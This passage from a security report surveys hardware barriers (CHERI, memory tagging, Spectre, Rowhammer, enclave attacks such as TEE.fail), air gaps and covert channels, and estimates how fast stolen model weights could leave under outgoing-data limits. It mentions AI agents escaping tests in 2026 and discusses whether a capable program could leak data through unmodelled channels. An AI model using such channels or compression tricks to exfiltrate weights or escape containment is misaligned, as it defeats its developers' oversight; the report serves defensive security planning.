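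The method resembles the proof about the queue in the section on seL4. The researchers described four properties that every CHERI instruction should have, and proved that any sequence of instructions with those properties obeys the rule. They then used Isabelle to check Morello's instructions, which Arm specifies in 62,000 lines, for these properties. The preparatory work took about 23 person-months and the main proof about 24. The main proof exposed several bugs while Arm could still fix them.

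The proof is about the instruction set, so a manufactured chip could still contain an error. It doesn't cover timing leaks or several processor cores working at once. It also assumes that trusted software controls the translation of memory addresses, and that nobody has attached a debugger or enabled the privileged instructions for creating capabilities.

Later work addresses some of these gaps. *Morello-Cerise* (2025) proved that an example program on Morello stays protected when arbitrary untrusted code runs alongside it. *Project Sunburst* (Ferris and Povey, 2025) reports that Tom Melham and Louis-Emile Ploix of Oxford University applied formal verification to CHERIoT-Ibex, a small processor core that uses CHERI.

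### How many past flaws CHERI would have stopped

Microsoft examined the memory-safety flaws reported to it in 2019 and counted a flaw as stopped if CHERI would have made a security update unnecessary. Grisenthwaite (2022) quotes its conclusion that CHERI, combined with other protections, would have stopped "at least two thirds" of them. If memory errors cause about 70% of all Microsoft's vulnerabilities, two thirds of them is a little under half of all its vulnerabilities. Bauereiss and colleagues give Microsoft's range as 30% to 70%, depending on how the software uses CHERI. Microsoft's analysis of use-after-free flaws was more abstract than its analysis of overflows.

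A separate study of open-source desktop software estimated that CHERI would have stopped 73.8% of past vulnerabilities. That figure includes the benefit of dividing the software into isolated compartments.

### Porting, performance and chips on sale

Most C code needs few changes to run on CHERI. Bauereiss and colleagues report that developers changed 0.18% of the lines in the FreeBSD kernel and 0.04% in the programs supplied with it. At the kernel's rate, developers would still have to find and change 1,800 lines in every million. *Biting the CHERI bullet* (2025) reports on 15 teams from industry and universities that spent 12 months evaluating CHERI by moving their own software to Morello boards. It also notes that hardware and software often stay in use for decades, which slows any change of processor.

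CHERI's pointers are twice as long as ordinary ones. *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?* (2026) found that, for programs that use many pointers, this halves the effective size of the processor's cache (its small, fast memory). The overall slowdown on a finished product is harder to estimate. The CHERI Alliance, an industry group, warns in *Morello* that the prototype's speed partly reflects its early hardware and tools, and shouldn't be the only basis for judging CHERI.

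In 2026, buyers can get small CHERI chips but not a mainstream phone, laptop or server that uses the technology. CHERI Alliance's *CHERI Products* lists these main options:

| Product | What it is |
|---|---|
| ICENI | a microcontroller for embedded devices |
| Sonata | a board for developing CHERI software |
| Codasip X730 | a processor design for chipmakers, with an evaluation kit |
| Morello | Arm's research prototype |

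The first ICENI chips came back from the factory by March 2026. CHERIoT's *ICENI on a development board* (2026) reports that they run at up to 250 MHz and have built-in protection against use after free. Its author co-founded the chips' manufacturer, SCI Semiconductor, which had planned mass production for 2026. The open-source chip project OpenTitan (2026) intends to offer CHERI as an option in its next security chip. Morello boards are available only on loan, and Arm says it has no plan to include the technology in its products.

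Rust and CHERI can also work together. SCI Semiconductor (2026) says its chips apply the same checks to unsafe Rust and to C, whose memory safety Rust's compiler can't guarantee.

### Memory tagging

Arm's Memory Tagging Extension (MTE) protects memory with less overhead. It gives each 16-byte block of memory a 4-bit tag and puts a matching tag in the unused bits of the pointer. If the tags differ, the processor reports an error. When a program frees memory, the allocator can change the tag so that old pointers no longer match.

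There are only 16 possible tags, so a bad access with a random tag passes about once in 16 tries. If the program restarts after each failure and chooses new tags, an attacker has a 48% chance of getting through within ten tries and a 96% chance within 50. The repeated crashes may alert a defender, but only if someone is monitoring the program. Allocators can ensure that neighbouring objects have different tags, so that a simple overflow into the next object always fails.

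MTE also depends on keeping the tags secret, because an attacker who knows a memory location's tag and can alter a pointer can give the pointer the same tag. *TikTag* (2024) showed that attackers can learn tags through speculative execution, a processor shortcut covered in the next section. The researchers could read the tag at any memory address in less than four seconds with over 95% success, and they used this to bypass MTE-based defences in Chrome and the Linux kernel. CHERI's tag bit is not a secret, so learning its value would not help anyone forge a capability.

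Apple introduced its own version, Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE), with the iPhone 17 in September 2025. It combines improved tagging with safer allocators and measures to keep the tags from leaking. Privacy Guides' *First Public Kernel Memory Exploit of on Apple's M5 Chip Found* (2026) quotes Apple's stated aim of making spyware much more expensive to develop and its admission that "there's no such thing as perfect security", so MIE counts as friction by the definition used here.

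Apple spent five years developing MIE. In May 2026 the security firm Calif announced that it had bypassed MIE on a Mac with an M5 chip. Calif's statement, quoted in *Memory Integrity Enforcement Exploit* (2026), describes an attack that starts from an ordinary user account and ends with full control of the machine. Anthropic's Mythos Preview helped find the two vulnerabilities and develop the exploit, which took five days according to 9to5Mac's *Calif team details how Anthropic Mythos helped build a working macOS exploit* (2026).

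The attack was data-only, and Calif did not claim to have guessed or leaked any tags. It also required an account on the Mac, so an attacker could not use it by itself to break in over the internet. According to CyberInsider, Calif privately gave Apple a 55-page report. Apple was reviewing the findings and preparing patches, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Uncovers Critical macOS Security Vulnerabilities* (2026). The public evidence for the bypass therefore comes mainly from Calif. MIE may still have made the attack harder, but nobody has published how long the same team would have needed without it.

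### Attacks that don't need a memory error

Suppose a website converts pictures with this line:

```
run the command: "convert " + filename
```

If a visitor names a file `cat.png; delete-everything`, many systems run the text after the semicolon as a second command. The program stays within its own memory, so neither Rust nor CHERI would detect anything wrong. They would also miss a login function that admits the wrong people, a folder of medical records that anyone can open, or a thief who signs in with a stolen password.

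Google has greatly reduced memory errors in Android, where other kinds of flaw made up more than 80% of the 2025 total. The split is less clear for flaws found by AI. OpenTitan states that more than half of them concern memory safety, but it gives no source and was announcing a chip with memory protection. There seems to be no published count of how many of the rest are logic errors, wrong permissions or injected commands. Memory errors may be overrepresented among flaws found by AI because they often crash the program, which lets an AI agent confirm them automatically, whereas recognising a logic error requires knowing what the program should do.

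CHERI can limit the damage from some of these other flaws. If the picture converter runs in a compartment with capabilities only for the picture and the result, an injected command can't reach other data in the same program. The operating system must also deny the converter access to other files and programs, since it could otherwise reach them through system calls. These limits don't help much against a stolen administrator password, because the thief gets all of the administrator's permissions.

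## Spectre, Rowhammer and attacks on secure enclaves

The proofs about seL4, Signal and the Morello processor apply to a model of a machine. In the model, a processor has registers and memory, and each instruction changes them as the manual describes. A real chip also takes time, draws power and stores bits as tiny electric charges. Attackers have used these properties to steal keys from correct programs and to change memory without writing to it.

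A side channel is an unintended effect of this kind that reveals a secret. Suppose a server checks a 16-byte authentication tag one byte at a time and stops at the first wrong byte. It then takes slightly longer to reject a forged tag whose first byte is right. An attacker who can measure the difference needs at most 256 guesses for each byte, or 4,096 for the whole tag, instead of up to $2^{128}$. Each guess needs several repetitions to average out noise. The server's answers are all correct, so a proof of their correctness would be valid despite the attack.

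### Spectre

A processor may have to wait several hundred clock cycles for a value from main memory. To avoid sitting idle, it predicts what the program will do next and starts executing those instructions, a technique called speculative execution. If the prediction is wrong, the processor restores its registers and resumes at the correct instruction.

Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018) showed in *Spectre Attacks* how to steal data this way. The victim is a piece of code like this one, which might belong to an operating system or a browser:

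```
if x < length:
    y = table[512 * list[x]]
```

The attacker may choose `x`, but the check should stop them from reading past the end of `list`. The attack has six steps:

1. The attacker runs the code many times with valid values of `x`, so that the processor comes to predict that the check will pass.
2. The attacker pushes `length` out of the cache by reading a lot of other data.
3. The attacker runs the code with an `x` far past the end of `list`, at the position of a secret byte. Say the byte is 83.
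4. While `length` is on its way from main memory, the processor runs ahead. It reads the 83 and then entry 512 × 83 of `table`, which it copies into the cache.
5. `length` arrives and the check fails. The processor undoes its work, so `y` never changes, but the table entry stays in the cache.
6. The attacker times a read of each of the 256 possible entries. Only the one for 83 comes back quickly.

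The researchers' unoptimised program read about 10 kilobytes a second this way on a Surface tablet. They also wrote a JavaScript version that read the private memory of the browser process running it. Chrome had made its clock less precise to hinder timing attacks, so they started a second thread that did nothing but count, and used the count as a clock.

The bounds check was correct. A proof that the program never reads past the end of `list` is still valid for the processor the manual describes. Rust's bounds checks compile to much the same instructions. The processor also behaved as documented. The manual described what instructions do to registers and memory, and the processor had restored both. It did not specify what could remain in the cache or how long a read could take. Kocher and colleagues concluded that Spectre undermines sandboxes, memory safety and proof-carrying code, because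 they all assume that the processor faithfully carries out safety checks.

### Eight years of patches

The simplest fix is to follow every branch with an instruction that stops the processor from running ahead, but this would make programs much slower. Makers chose fixes that slow programs less, such as clearing the branch predictor before sensitive code runs. Kocher and colleagues had warned that any countermeasure in software or microcode (the updatable instructions inside a processor) should be considered a stop-gap.

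Two attacks in 2026 support them. TONTOU, by Daniël Trujillo and Mengjia Yan of MIT, exploits the short gap between clearing the predictor and using it. Digital Trends' *MIT researchers found a new Spectre attack* reports that this gap is two instructions long in one AMD defence. An ordinary program can set off very frequent timer interrupts until one lands in the gap and spoils the predictor again. Clubic's *Huit ans après Spectre, des chercheurs contournent encore eIBRS et Safe RET* reports that the attack read kernel memory at 5.47 bytes a second on an older AMD processor with all the default protections on. It found the file of password hashes in five of ten runs, and a successful run took 18 minutes on average. AMD released a patch. Intel plans no further fix because it thinks real attacks would depend on too many conditions.

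The second attack, Branch Target Reuse, is much faster. Browsers and the Linux kernel translate some programs into machine code at run time and later replace that code at the same address. The processor may still predict a jump to a location that was a valid target only in the old code. Researchers in Amsterdam and Pisa used this to read a password hash at more than 5 kilobytes a second on recent Intel chips, according to TechRadar's *Notorious Spectre CPU vulnerability returns targeting JIT engines*. *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks* (Kovacs, 2026) lists AMD and Arm processors as exposed too.

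### Rowhammer

Rowhammer lets an attacker change memory, which Spectre does not. Main memory stores each bit as a charge in a tiny cell. The charge leaks, so the memory rewrites every row of cells about every 64 milliseconds. Reading a row disturbs the charge in the rows beside it. In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues found that reading one row often enough between two rewrites could flip bits in its neighbours, in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. The weakest module needed about 139,000 reads, and a processor can make more than a million between rewrites.

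Rowhammer's bit flips can break the isolation between programs. The processor uses page tables to decide which real memory a program can reach, and keeps these tables in memory that ordinary programs can't write to. Suppose an entry maps one of the attacker's addresses to page 1000, and a flipped bit turns 1000 into 1016. If page 1016 holds another of the attacker's page tables, the attacker can now write any entries they like and reach all of memory. The attacker can improve the odds by first making the system create thousands of page tables. seL4's proofs that the kernel never makes a forbidden write don't rule out this attack, because the bit changes without being written.

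Graphics cards are vulnerable too. According to *GDDRHammer et GeForge* (2026), two teams showed in April 2026 that an unprivileged program on an Nvidia card could flip bits in the card's page tables, then read and write all of the main processor's memory. Nvidia had advised customers to turn on error correction, which slows the card by roughly 10%. Sims, in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs*, reports that error correction can only slow such attacks. It typically repairs one wrong bit in each group and detects two, so an attacker who flips three may get through. GPUThor, an attack disclosed in August, defeated error correction on Nvidia workstation cards (Amir, 2026, *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected*). Sims had found no reports of criminals using Rowhammer.

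A better repair is to count the reads of each row and rewrite the neighbouring rows before the count gets high enough to flip bits. If the chosen limit is safe for the weakest cell, this would be a hard barrier, because it covers every pattern of reads. A memory standard revised in 2024 includes such counters. But the safe limit keeps falling as cells shrink, and by 2020 bits in some chips flipped after about 4,800 reads. In 2023 researchers found RowPress, in which holding a row open for longer causes flips after far fewer reads, so a limit chosen without knowing about it would have been too high.

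### Secure enclaves and remote attestation

A company that rents a cloud server normally has to trust the cloud provider, whose staff control the operating system and the machine. Secure enclaves are meant to reduce the need for that trust. The processor encrypts a program's memory and keeps other software, including the operating system, out of it. Intel's SGX protects single programs this way, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines.

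The customer needs proof that their program is in an enclave before sending it any secrets. In remote attestation, the processor computes a hash of the program and signs it with a key that only genuine chips should have. The customer checks the signature, compares the hash with the expected one, and sends the secrets over an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave. Anyone who has a copy of the signing key can sign a false report that a program in ordinary memory is in an enclave. A customer who accepts reports from any genuine chip therefore relies on the key in every such chip staying secret, including the chips that attackers have bought.

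### Battering RAM and TEE.fail

Two attacks published in autumn 2025 used an interposer, a small circuit board between the processor and a memory module.

Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used an interposer that cost less than €50. The interposer alters the address signals so that two addresses that the processor treats as separate reach the same memory cells. Attackers can then reach protected data through an address the processor lets them use. According to Intel, this gave the researchers arbitrary read and write access to memory protected by SGX. The attack also worked on AMD servers. It needs brief access to the motherboard, which a maintenance worker would have.

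In the TEE.fail attack, the attacker observes the data passing to and from a memory module without altering it. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), who summarise the attack in *Poster*, built their equipment for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a soldering iron. Earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. The attacker also has to modify the operating system's kernel so that the data they want ends up on the module they are observing.

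The attack works because the processor encrypts the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext every time. Intel's attestation software signs with a method that needs a fresh secret number $k$ for each signature. The program handles $k$ a few bits at a time and uses each group of bits to pick a value from a small table. The researchers recorded what each table value looked like when encrypted, and could then recognise which one the program had picked. If the groups are four bits long, the table has 16 values and 64 matches reveal a 256-bit $k$. A signature contains two numbers $r$ and $s$ with

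$$s = k^{-1}(h + r d) \bmod n,$$

where $h$ is the hash of the signed message, $n$ is a public constant and $d$ is the private key. Anyone who knows $k$ can rearrange this to get $d = (sk - h)/r \bmod n$.

The researchers extracted the attestation key from a fully updated Intel server using a single signature. With the key, they could pass off unprotected programs as TDX virtual machines, and they used another computer's Nvidia attestation as if it were their own. They also took a key from the Secret network, a blockchain that runs private contracts in SGX. That key gave access to the master key shared by all the network's nodes. On AMD's newest servers, they extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine.

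### The makers' reply

Neither company accepted the attacks as flaws in its product. Intel pointed to a 2021 document that excluded them, and it kept that position in its *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that physical attacks are out of scope and that it plans no mitigation.

The reply is accurate, since the assumption was in writing. But under that assumption, the protection does not cover the cloud provider, one of the parties many customers most wanted to keep out. Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that an enclave can stop a cloud provider from seeing what a customer computes, and that the provider controls both the motherboard and the kernel. The problem is worse on blockchains that let anyone join with their own server, because the attacker owns the hardware. Some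 of these networks now check that a server is in a known data centre, which requires trusting the data centre's operator again.

Chip makers could have kept stronger encryption. Intel's earlier enclaves for PCs also detected altered or replayed memory, but supported only 512 megabytes. The server version dropped those checks to support a terabyte. Intel says an integrity mode on newer server chips gives some protection against attacks like Battering RAM. That mode wouldn't hide the repeated ciphertexts that TEE.fail exploits, and Intel told Chuang and colleagues that microcode can't change how existing chips encrypt memory.

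Enclaves have also failed against attackers they were supposed to stop. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) describes an attack that needs no physical access. A malicious host uses an undocumented control bit to shift a protected virtual machine's stack pointer, which marks where a program keeps its working data. The researchers used this to recover an RSA key and run their own code in the virtual machine's kernel. AMD issued microcode updates. In November 2026 Intel disclosed critical flaws in its TDX software, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday*. On this record, an enclave hinders an intruder who has taken over the host's software but can't be relied on to stop one.

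### Constant-time code

To fix the tag check, a programmer can compare all 16 bytes every time and decide only at the end. *RTL Verification for Secure Speculation Using Contract Shadow Logic* (2024) gives the general rule that a program must never use a secret as the address of data or an instruction, or as the input to a circuit whose timing depends on its input. Following this rule is practical in cryptographic libraries because their code is short, but not in a browser or database, where nearly everything the program does depends on its data.

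Constant-time code is a hard barrier against timing attacks if the processor's manual lists every way that data can affect timing, which it hasn't always done. The 2022 attack Hertzbleed used the fact that processors lower their clock speed when they draw too much power. Some data take more power to process than others, so constant-time code can still run slower on some secrets. In 2024 the GoFetch attack exploited a circuit in Apple's chips that fetches data in advance and treats any value that looks like an address as one. The attack extracted keys from constant-time code, including code for Kyber, the design behind ML-KEM. Constant-time code also doesn't protect against an attacker who can read the memory bus, and TEE.fail took keys from such code on AMD servers this way.

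### Contracts between hardware and software

Kocher and colleagues asked for instruction sets that state what a processor may leak. Guarnieri, Köpf and colleagues (2020) worked out how to write such statements in *Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation*. Let $L(p,s)$ be everything that the contract allows program $p$ to reveal when it runs with secret $s$, such as the addresses it uses if the processor never runs ahead. Let $T(p,s)$ be everything an attacker can measure. The processor keeps the contract if, for every program and every pair of secrets,

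$$\text{if } L(p,s) = L(p,s') \text{ then } T(p,s) = T(p,s').$$

In the Spectre example, a processor that never ran ahead would stop at the failed check and not touch `table`, so $L$ is the same whether the secret byte is 83 or 84. But on a vulnerable chip, the secret byte determines which table entry comes back quickly, so $T$ differs and the chip violates the contract. With such a contract, chipmakers have a definite property to prove about their designs, and programmers know which precautions they still have to take.

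So far researchers have mostly checked small open-source processors. Work on the theory continues, for example in *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (2026). A proof about a circuit design also covers only the effects that the design describes. Checking the design would catch Spectre, because the design includes the cache and the predictor, but it would miss Rowhammer, because the design doesn't describe electric charge leaking between memory cells.

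### Dividing or simplifying the hardware

An operating system can also stop programs from sharing the parts of the processor that leak. A cache stores each piece of memory in a place that depends on its address, so the system can give two programs addresses that map to different regions of the cache. It can't divide some parts, such as the branch predictor, but it can run the programs in fixed time slots and clear those parts in between. Each program then gets less cache, and the processor sits idle when a program has nothing to do in its time slot.

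Most processors have no instruction that clears everything. In 2021, Nils Wistoff and colleagues added one to an open-source RISC-V core, and it closed every timing channel they measured. On such hardware, partitioning can be a hard barrier between programs that take turns on one core, but only for the parts that the system divides or clears. Programs on different cores still compete for the connection to main memory.

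Simpler processors avoid some of the problem. The Raspberry Pi computers on sale in January 2018 were immune to Spectre because their processors didn't run ahead in this way. Such processors are slower, which matters little in a chip that only stores keys and signs messages but a great deal in a server.

The strongest fix is to give important secrets their own machine and run no untrusted programs on it. An attacker then can't mistrain its branch predictor with their own code or hammer its memory from a neighbouring program. They can still learn whatever the machine reveals over its network connection. In 2018 researchers used a Spectre attack called NetSpectre to leak memory over a network at about 15 bits an hour, a rate at which a 256-bit key takes about 17 hours. (The section on air gaps covers signals that escape without a network connection.) A dedicated machine costs more because nobody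 else can use its spare capacity, and sharing spare capacity is much of what makes cloud computing cheap.

### How far insight helps the attacker

Greater insight may help attackers more here than in any of the earlier cases. Nobody has a complete list of a chip's physical effects, whereas a mathematician attacking ML-KEM can write down the whole problem. Processors with speculative execution had been on sale for more than twenty years before several teams independently discovered Spectre at about the same time. Attackers can practise in private on a chip they own, as they can with software, but a discovery about a chip stays useful for longer, because owners may keep using a vulnerable chip for years after the maker learns of the problem.

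Researchers were automating parts of this search before language models could help. Osiris, a tool from 2021, looked for new side channels by running random sequences of instructions and timing them. In 2026 several groups gave such work to AI agents. *uGen* (2026) uses agents to write demonstration code for attacks on processors, and *ProcReverser* (2026) uses them to work out a chip's undocumented internals from the outside. *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis* (2026) uses them to find leaks, and noted in May that nobody had studied this approach systematically. The press credits TONTOU, Branch Target Reuse and the graphics-card attacks to university teams, so there is no clear public case yet of an AI discovering an effect as new as Spectre. But agents are already good at patient trial and error, which is much of the work behind an attack like TONTOU.

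An attacker who discovers a new effect still needs a way to cause it and a way to measure it. In most of the attacks in this section, the attacker did both by running code on the same hardware as the secret. Keeping the secret on a separate machine blocks this method, even for effects that nobody has discovered. Constant-time code and contracts protect only against effects that somebody has already listed.

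## Air gaps, data diodes and limits on outgoing data

Giving a secret its own machine keeps hostile programs off the hardware, but a network connection still lets attackers in and stolen data out. Engineers can remove the connection, make it one-way, or limit how much it carries. If they do this with physical parts rather than settings, no program on the machine can undo it.

### Three physical arrangements

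A machine or network with no connection to the outside has an air gap. The AI agents that escaped from tests in 2026 were contained only by software and its settings. With an air gap, a wrong setting can't open a connection to the outside because there is no cable. An air gap protects both secrecy and integrity against anyone on the internet, but people still have to bring in updates and take out results, usually on disks or memory sticks.

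A data diode protects different things depending on which way it points. A power station can point one outwards, so that head office sees the turbine readings but nobody there can send the turbines a command. An intelligence agency can point one inwards, so that analysts on a secret network can receive outside reports but the network can't send anything back. A malicious file could still enter the agency's network and destroy data. Installing two diodes in opposite directions creates an ordinary two-way link.

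Most network software relies on the receiver to confirm each packet, which a diode makes impossible. The sender has to repeat the data or add error-correcting codes instead. If the link randomly loses one packet in a hundred, sending three copies cuts the loss to one in a million.

The third arrangement is a link with a fixed capacity, such as a circuit that sends one bit at each tick of a clock. At 1,000 ticks a second, at most 10.8 megabytes can leave in a day, whatever software is running. The circuit has to send a bit at every tick, even when there is no data to send, because if a program could leave a tick empty, each tick would have three possible values and could carry up to $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58, bits.

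| Arrangement | What it bounds | Protects secrecy? | Protects integrity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air gap | all network traffic | yes | yes |
| Diode pointing in | outgoing data | yes | no |
| Diode pointing out | incoming data | no | yes |
| Outgoing link with fixed capacity | outgoing bits per second | only for large amounts of data | no |

Every row assumes that there is no other path.

### How Stuxnet crossed an air gap

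The control systems at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz had no internet connection, but a worm called Stuxnet reached them. Security researchers discovered it in 2010. Most accounts attribute it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has confirmed this.

Stuxnet spread on memory sticks. A flaw in the Windows code that draws icons for shortcut files let a specially made shortcut run a program as soon as someone viewed the folder containing it. The worm then used other flaws to spread from the first PC across the local network, looking for computers that engineers used to program Siemens controllers. If the equipment matched the arrangement at Natanz, Stuxnet changed the controllers' code. The centrifuges then ran too fast and too slow at intervals, while the operators' screens showed nothing wrong. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges around that time.

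The attackers probably infected Iranian contractors first and waited for someone to carry the worm into the plant. Journalists reported in 2019 that an engineer recruited by Dutch intelligence had brought in an early version. In either case, the worm didn't need a connection back to its makers, because they had written the whole plan into the program, which required detailed knowledge of the plant.

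A data diode that only let data out of the plant would not have stopped Stuxnet, because it was carried in on a memory stick. A rule that computers run only signed software might not have helped either, because Stuxnet's drivers had valid signatures, made with keys stolen from two Taiwanese companies. The plant would have needed to accept only software that its own staff had inspected and signed.

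### Shannon's limit on a channel

Stuxnet's makers wanted to damage machines. A thief also has to get data out, perhaps by making a light blink or a fan change speed. No clock circuit limits such a path, but a formula that Shannon published in 1948 does:

$$C = B \log_2\left(1 + \frac{S}{N}\right).$$

Here $C$ is the capacity in bits per second, $B$ is the bandwidth (the width of the frequency range the path carries, in hertz), and $S$ and $N$ are the power of the signal and of the noise at the receiver. A signal limited to $B$ hertz can take $2B$ independent values each second. Because of the noise, the receiver can distinguish only about $\sqrt{1+S/N}$ levels for each value, so each value carries about $\frac{1}{2}\log_2(1+S/N)$ bits. Multiplying the values per second by the bits per value gives the formula.

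Shannon proved that suitable codes can make errors as rare as the user likes below this rate, but that no code can do so above it, including codes nobody has invented yet. The formula assumes random noise with a bell-shaped distribution. The defender also needs the right values for $B$, $S$ and $N$, which an attacker can change. For example, moving a microphone closer raises $S$, and a better antenna can reduce $N$.

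Limiting the capacity of an outgoing path protects large secrets far better than short ones. One terabyte is $8 \times 10^{12}$ bits. Sending it at 1 kilobit per second takes $8 \times 10^9$ seconds, or about 250 years. Sending a 256-bit key takes only about four minutes, even at 1 bit per second. A strict limit can therefore protect the weights of a large AI model (the billions or trillions of numbers it learned in training), but not passwords and keys.

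The thief doesn't need the whole key. After 200 seconds at 1 bit per second, only 56 bits are missing, and a machine that tests a trillion keys a second can try all the possibilities in 20 hours. Changing the key every minute would help, but only if the machine erases each old key and the hostile program can't read whatever generates the next one. It is safer to keep the key in a separate chip that never outputs it.

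### Light, sound, heat and radio

A program that sends data across an air gap needs a covert channel, a path that nobody intended for communication. *COVID-bit* (2022) describes the order of such an attack. The attacker first has to breach the air gap, spread through the network and collect the data, and only then can the program transmit anything. (Spies can also pick up stray signals from an uninfected computer, but they get only what it happens to give off.)

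A program can use the activity light on a hard drive as a covert channel. The light comes on when the drive is busy, so the program can read a file to send a 1 and pause to send a 0. At high speed, an ordinary camera taking 60 pictures a second would miss most of the blinks, so the attacker needs a faster light sensor. *Fansmitter* (2016) used the noise of cooling fans to send data, which works on computers without loudspeakers. The program AirHopper turns a video cable into a weak radio transmitter. In *BitWhisper* (2015), one computer warms up and the temperature sensors in its neighbour detect the change. Messages can travel in both directions.

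The table uses the maximum rates and typical distances that *LED-it-GO* (2017) collected. The times follow from those rates.

| Channel | Maximum rate | Distance | Time for a 256-bit key | Time for one terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio, fastest method | 4,800 bits per second | about 5–10 m | 0.05 seconds | 53 years |
| Hard-drive light | 4,000 bits per second | line of sight | 0.06 seconds | 63 years |
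| Sound, fastest method | under 100 bits per second | about 15 m | over 2.5 seconds | over 2,500 years |
| Fan noise | 900 bits per hour | at most about 15 m | 17 minutes | 1 million years |
| Heat | 8 bits per hour | 40 cm | 32 hours | 114 million years |

Distance and shielding reduce the signal power $S$. In open space, radio power falls to a quarter when the distance doubles. For signals much weaker than the noise, Shannon's formula is close to $C = 1.44\,B\,S/N$, so capacity falls in proportion to signal power. Suppose a radio signal has a bandwidth of 1,000 hertz and is as strong as the noise, which allows 1,000 bits per second. A shielded room that cuts the signal's power by a factor of a million reduces this to 0.0014 bits per second. In theory, a 256-bit key could still leak in about two days. If the room cut the power by a factor of ten billion, the leak would take about 56 years.

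*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI models from the most capable governments, combines several such measures. It bans windows unless safety rules require them, and any such window must block light and radio signals. Walls must muffle sound and block radio signals, and the power supply must be treated so that signals can't escape along the mains. Staff may not bring in wireless devices, including the phones that many of these attacks would use as receivers.

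Every kind of shield lets some signals through. A Faraday cage (a metal enclosure) blocks radio well, but slowly changing magnetic fields pass through it much more easily. *ODINI* (2018) used such fields to get data out of computers inside Faraday cages. Distance is a good defense, because the power a receiver can pick up from a small magnetic source falls about 64-fold when the distance doubles.

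### How thieves can change the calculation

Compressing the model is the most obvious way for a thief to steal it faster under a limit on outgoing data. Companies that run a compressed model need it to stay fast and accurate, which limits how far they can compress it. In *Unweight*, Cloudflare reported shrinking a model by 22% without losing quality. A thief can compress the model much further, because they can spend time repairing it after stealing it.

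Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, tested this on a small model with 1.5 billion weights. They grouped the weights, replaced each group with the closest entry in a short list of patterns, and repeated the process on the remaining errors. This reduced each weight from 16 bits to 1.15. They then repaired the model with further training on about 0.01% as much text as the original training used. Its score on a broad multiple-choice test fell from 56.5% to 54.9%.

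A larger model, with 7 billion weights, did worse. It was compressed to about 1.5 bits per weight and had much less repair training, and its score fell from 70.5% to 48.5%. For a model with 70 billion weights, Brown and colleagues suggest that 160-fold compression may be possible, but they measured only how closely the compressed weights matched the originals and did not test the repaired model. A theft that would take 250 years without compression would take about 16 years at 16-fold compression and about 19 months at 160-fold.

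Their paper also works out how long a thief would need if the only way out were the model's answers to customers. With a model of $M$ bits, compressed to a fraction $c$ of its size, the theft takes

$$T = \frac{M\,c}{E\,N_u\,s} \text{ days},$$

where $N_u$ is the number of accounts the thief controls, $E$ is the number of bits each receives in a day, and $s$ is the share of those bits that can hide stolen data. Brown and colleagues assume a model of 1.8 trillion weights, 200,000 accounts and a hidden share of one tenth. If each account receives ten pages of text a day, the theft takes 6,000 days without compression and 188 days with 32-fold compression. If the defender has a 0.1% chance of noticing each day, the thief's chance of success rises from 0.25% to 83%. Adding one picture per account per day shortens the compressed theft to under four days. The daily chance of detection is a guess,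 and the model keeps it the same no matter how much the thief sends.

Ryan Greenblatt of the research group Redwood Research proposed limits on outgoing data in 2024. A company that sells access to its model can't set the limit very low, because its customers need the model's output. *Text compression can be used to help secure model weights* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) estimates very roughly that OpenAI produces a terabyte of text a day and that a leading model is about a terabyte. If so, a limit just high enough to serve customers would let a thief send out the whole model in a day, though no customer would get service that day.

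They propose compressing the answers so that the limit can be lower. A language model predicts each next word, and the sender transmits only the information needed to correct the predictions. In their tests on chatbot conversations, specially adapted models reduced the text to about 9% of its original size, which would extend a one-day theft to eleven days. But a thief who could compress the weights 16-fold would then need only about 17 hours. The proposal relies on text being easier to compress than weights, and Brown and colleagues' results cast doubt on that.

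A thief may also want something smaller than the whole model. Companies often adapt a model with a small add-on file called a LoRA, which Rinberg and colleagues put at 10 to 200 megabytes. Sending one out at 1 kilobit per second would take between 22 hours and 19 days. A 100-kilobyte description of how to train the model would take 13 minutes.

If the thief already has an encrypted copy of the weights, perhaps from a stolen backup disk, they need to get only the key out. The limit also has to apply to the total across all outgoing paths. A thousand machines that each leak 1 kilobit per second through separate channels could send a terabyte in about three months.

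### Channels that nobody has modelled

Some people doubt that an air gap could contain a very capable program, because the program might find a channel that nobody has thought of. This doubt has some support, since researchers have repeatedly found new channels in ordinary computers, including the status lights on network routers in *xLED* (2017), and nobody can show that the list is complete.

The many tricks for getting data out of an isolated machine rely on a few physical carriers. A signal has to leave as light, radio, a slower electric or magnetic field, vibration, heat, a current in a wire, or an object that somebody carries out. A wall that blocks radio works no matter which component produced the signal or how the program encoded the data. Someone outside also needs the right instrument within range, which a program on an isolated machine can't arrange alone. A nearby computer could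 serve as the receiver if an attacker had infected it too, so networked machines should be kept well away.

Shannon's formula limits the data rate even for a program that can use unlimited bandwidth. At room temperature, a receiver needs at least $2.9 \times 10^{-21}$ joules for each bit, which is also Landauer's minimum for erasing a bit. This limit is too loose to be reassuring. If a trillionth of a watt reached the receiver, the limit would allow up to about 350 million bits per second, and a cooled receiver could receive more.

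So no theorem shows that a computer's stray signals are too weak to carry a whole model. To send an uncompressed terabyte in a month, a program would need about 3 million bits per second, 640 times the fastest rate in the table. With 16-fold compression, it would need only 40 times the fastest rate. That is a comfortable margin against the published methods, but the rates come from experiments by people, and a more able program could reduce the margin. Shielding and distance increase it even if nobody knows which method the program would use. There is hardly any margin for a short key, since even the heat channel could carry one in under two days.

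### Security levels for model weights

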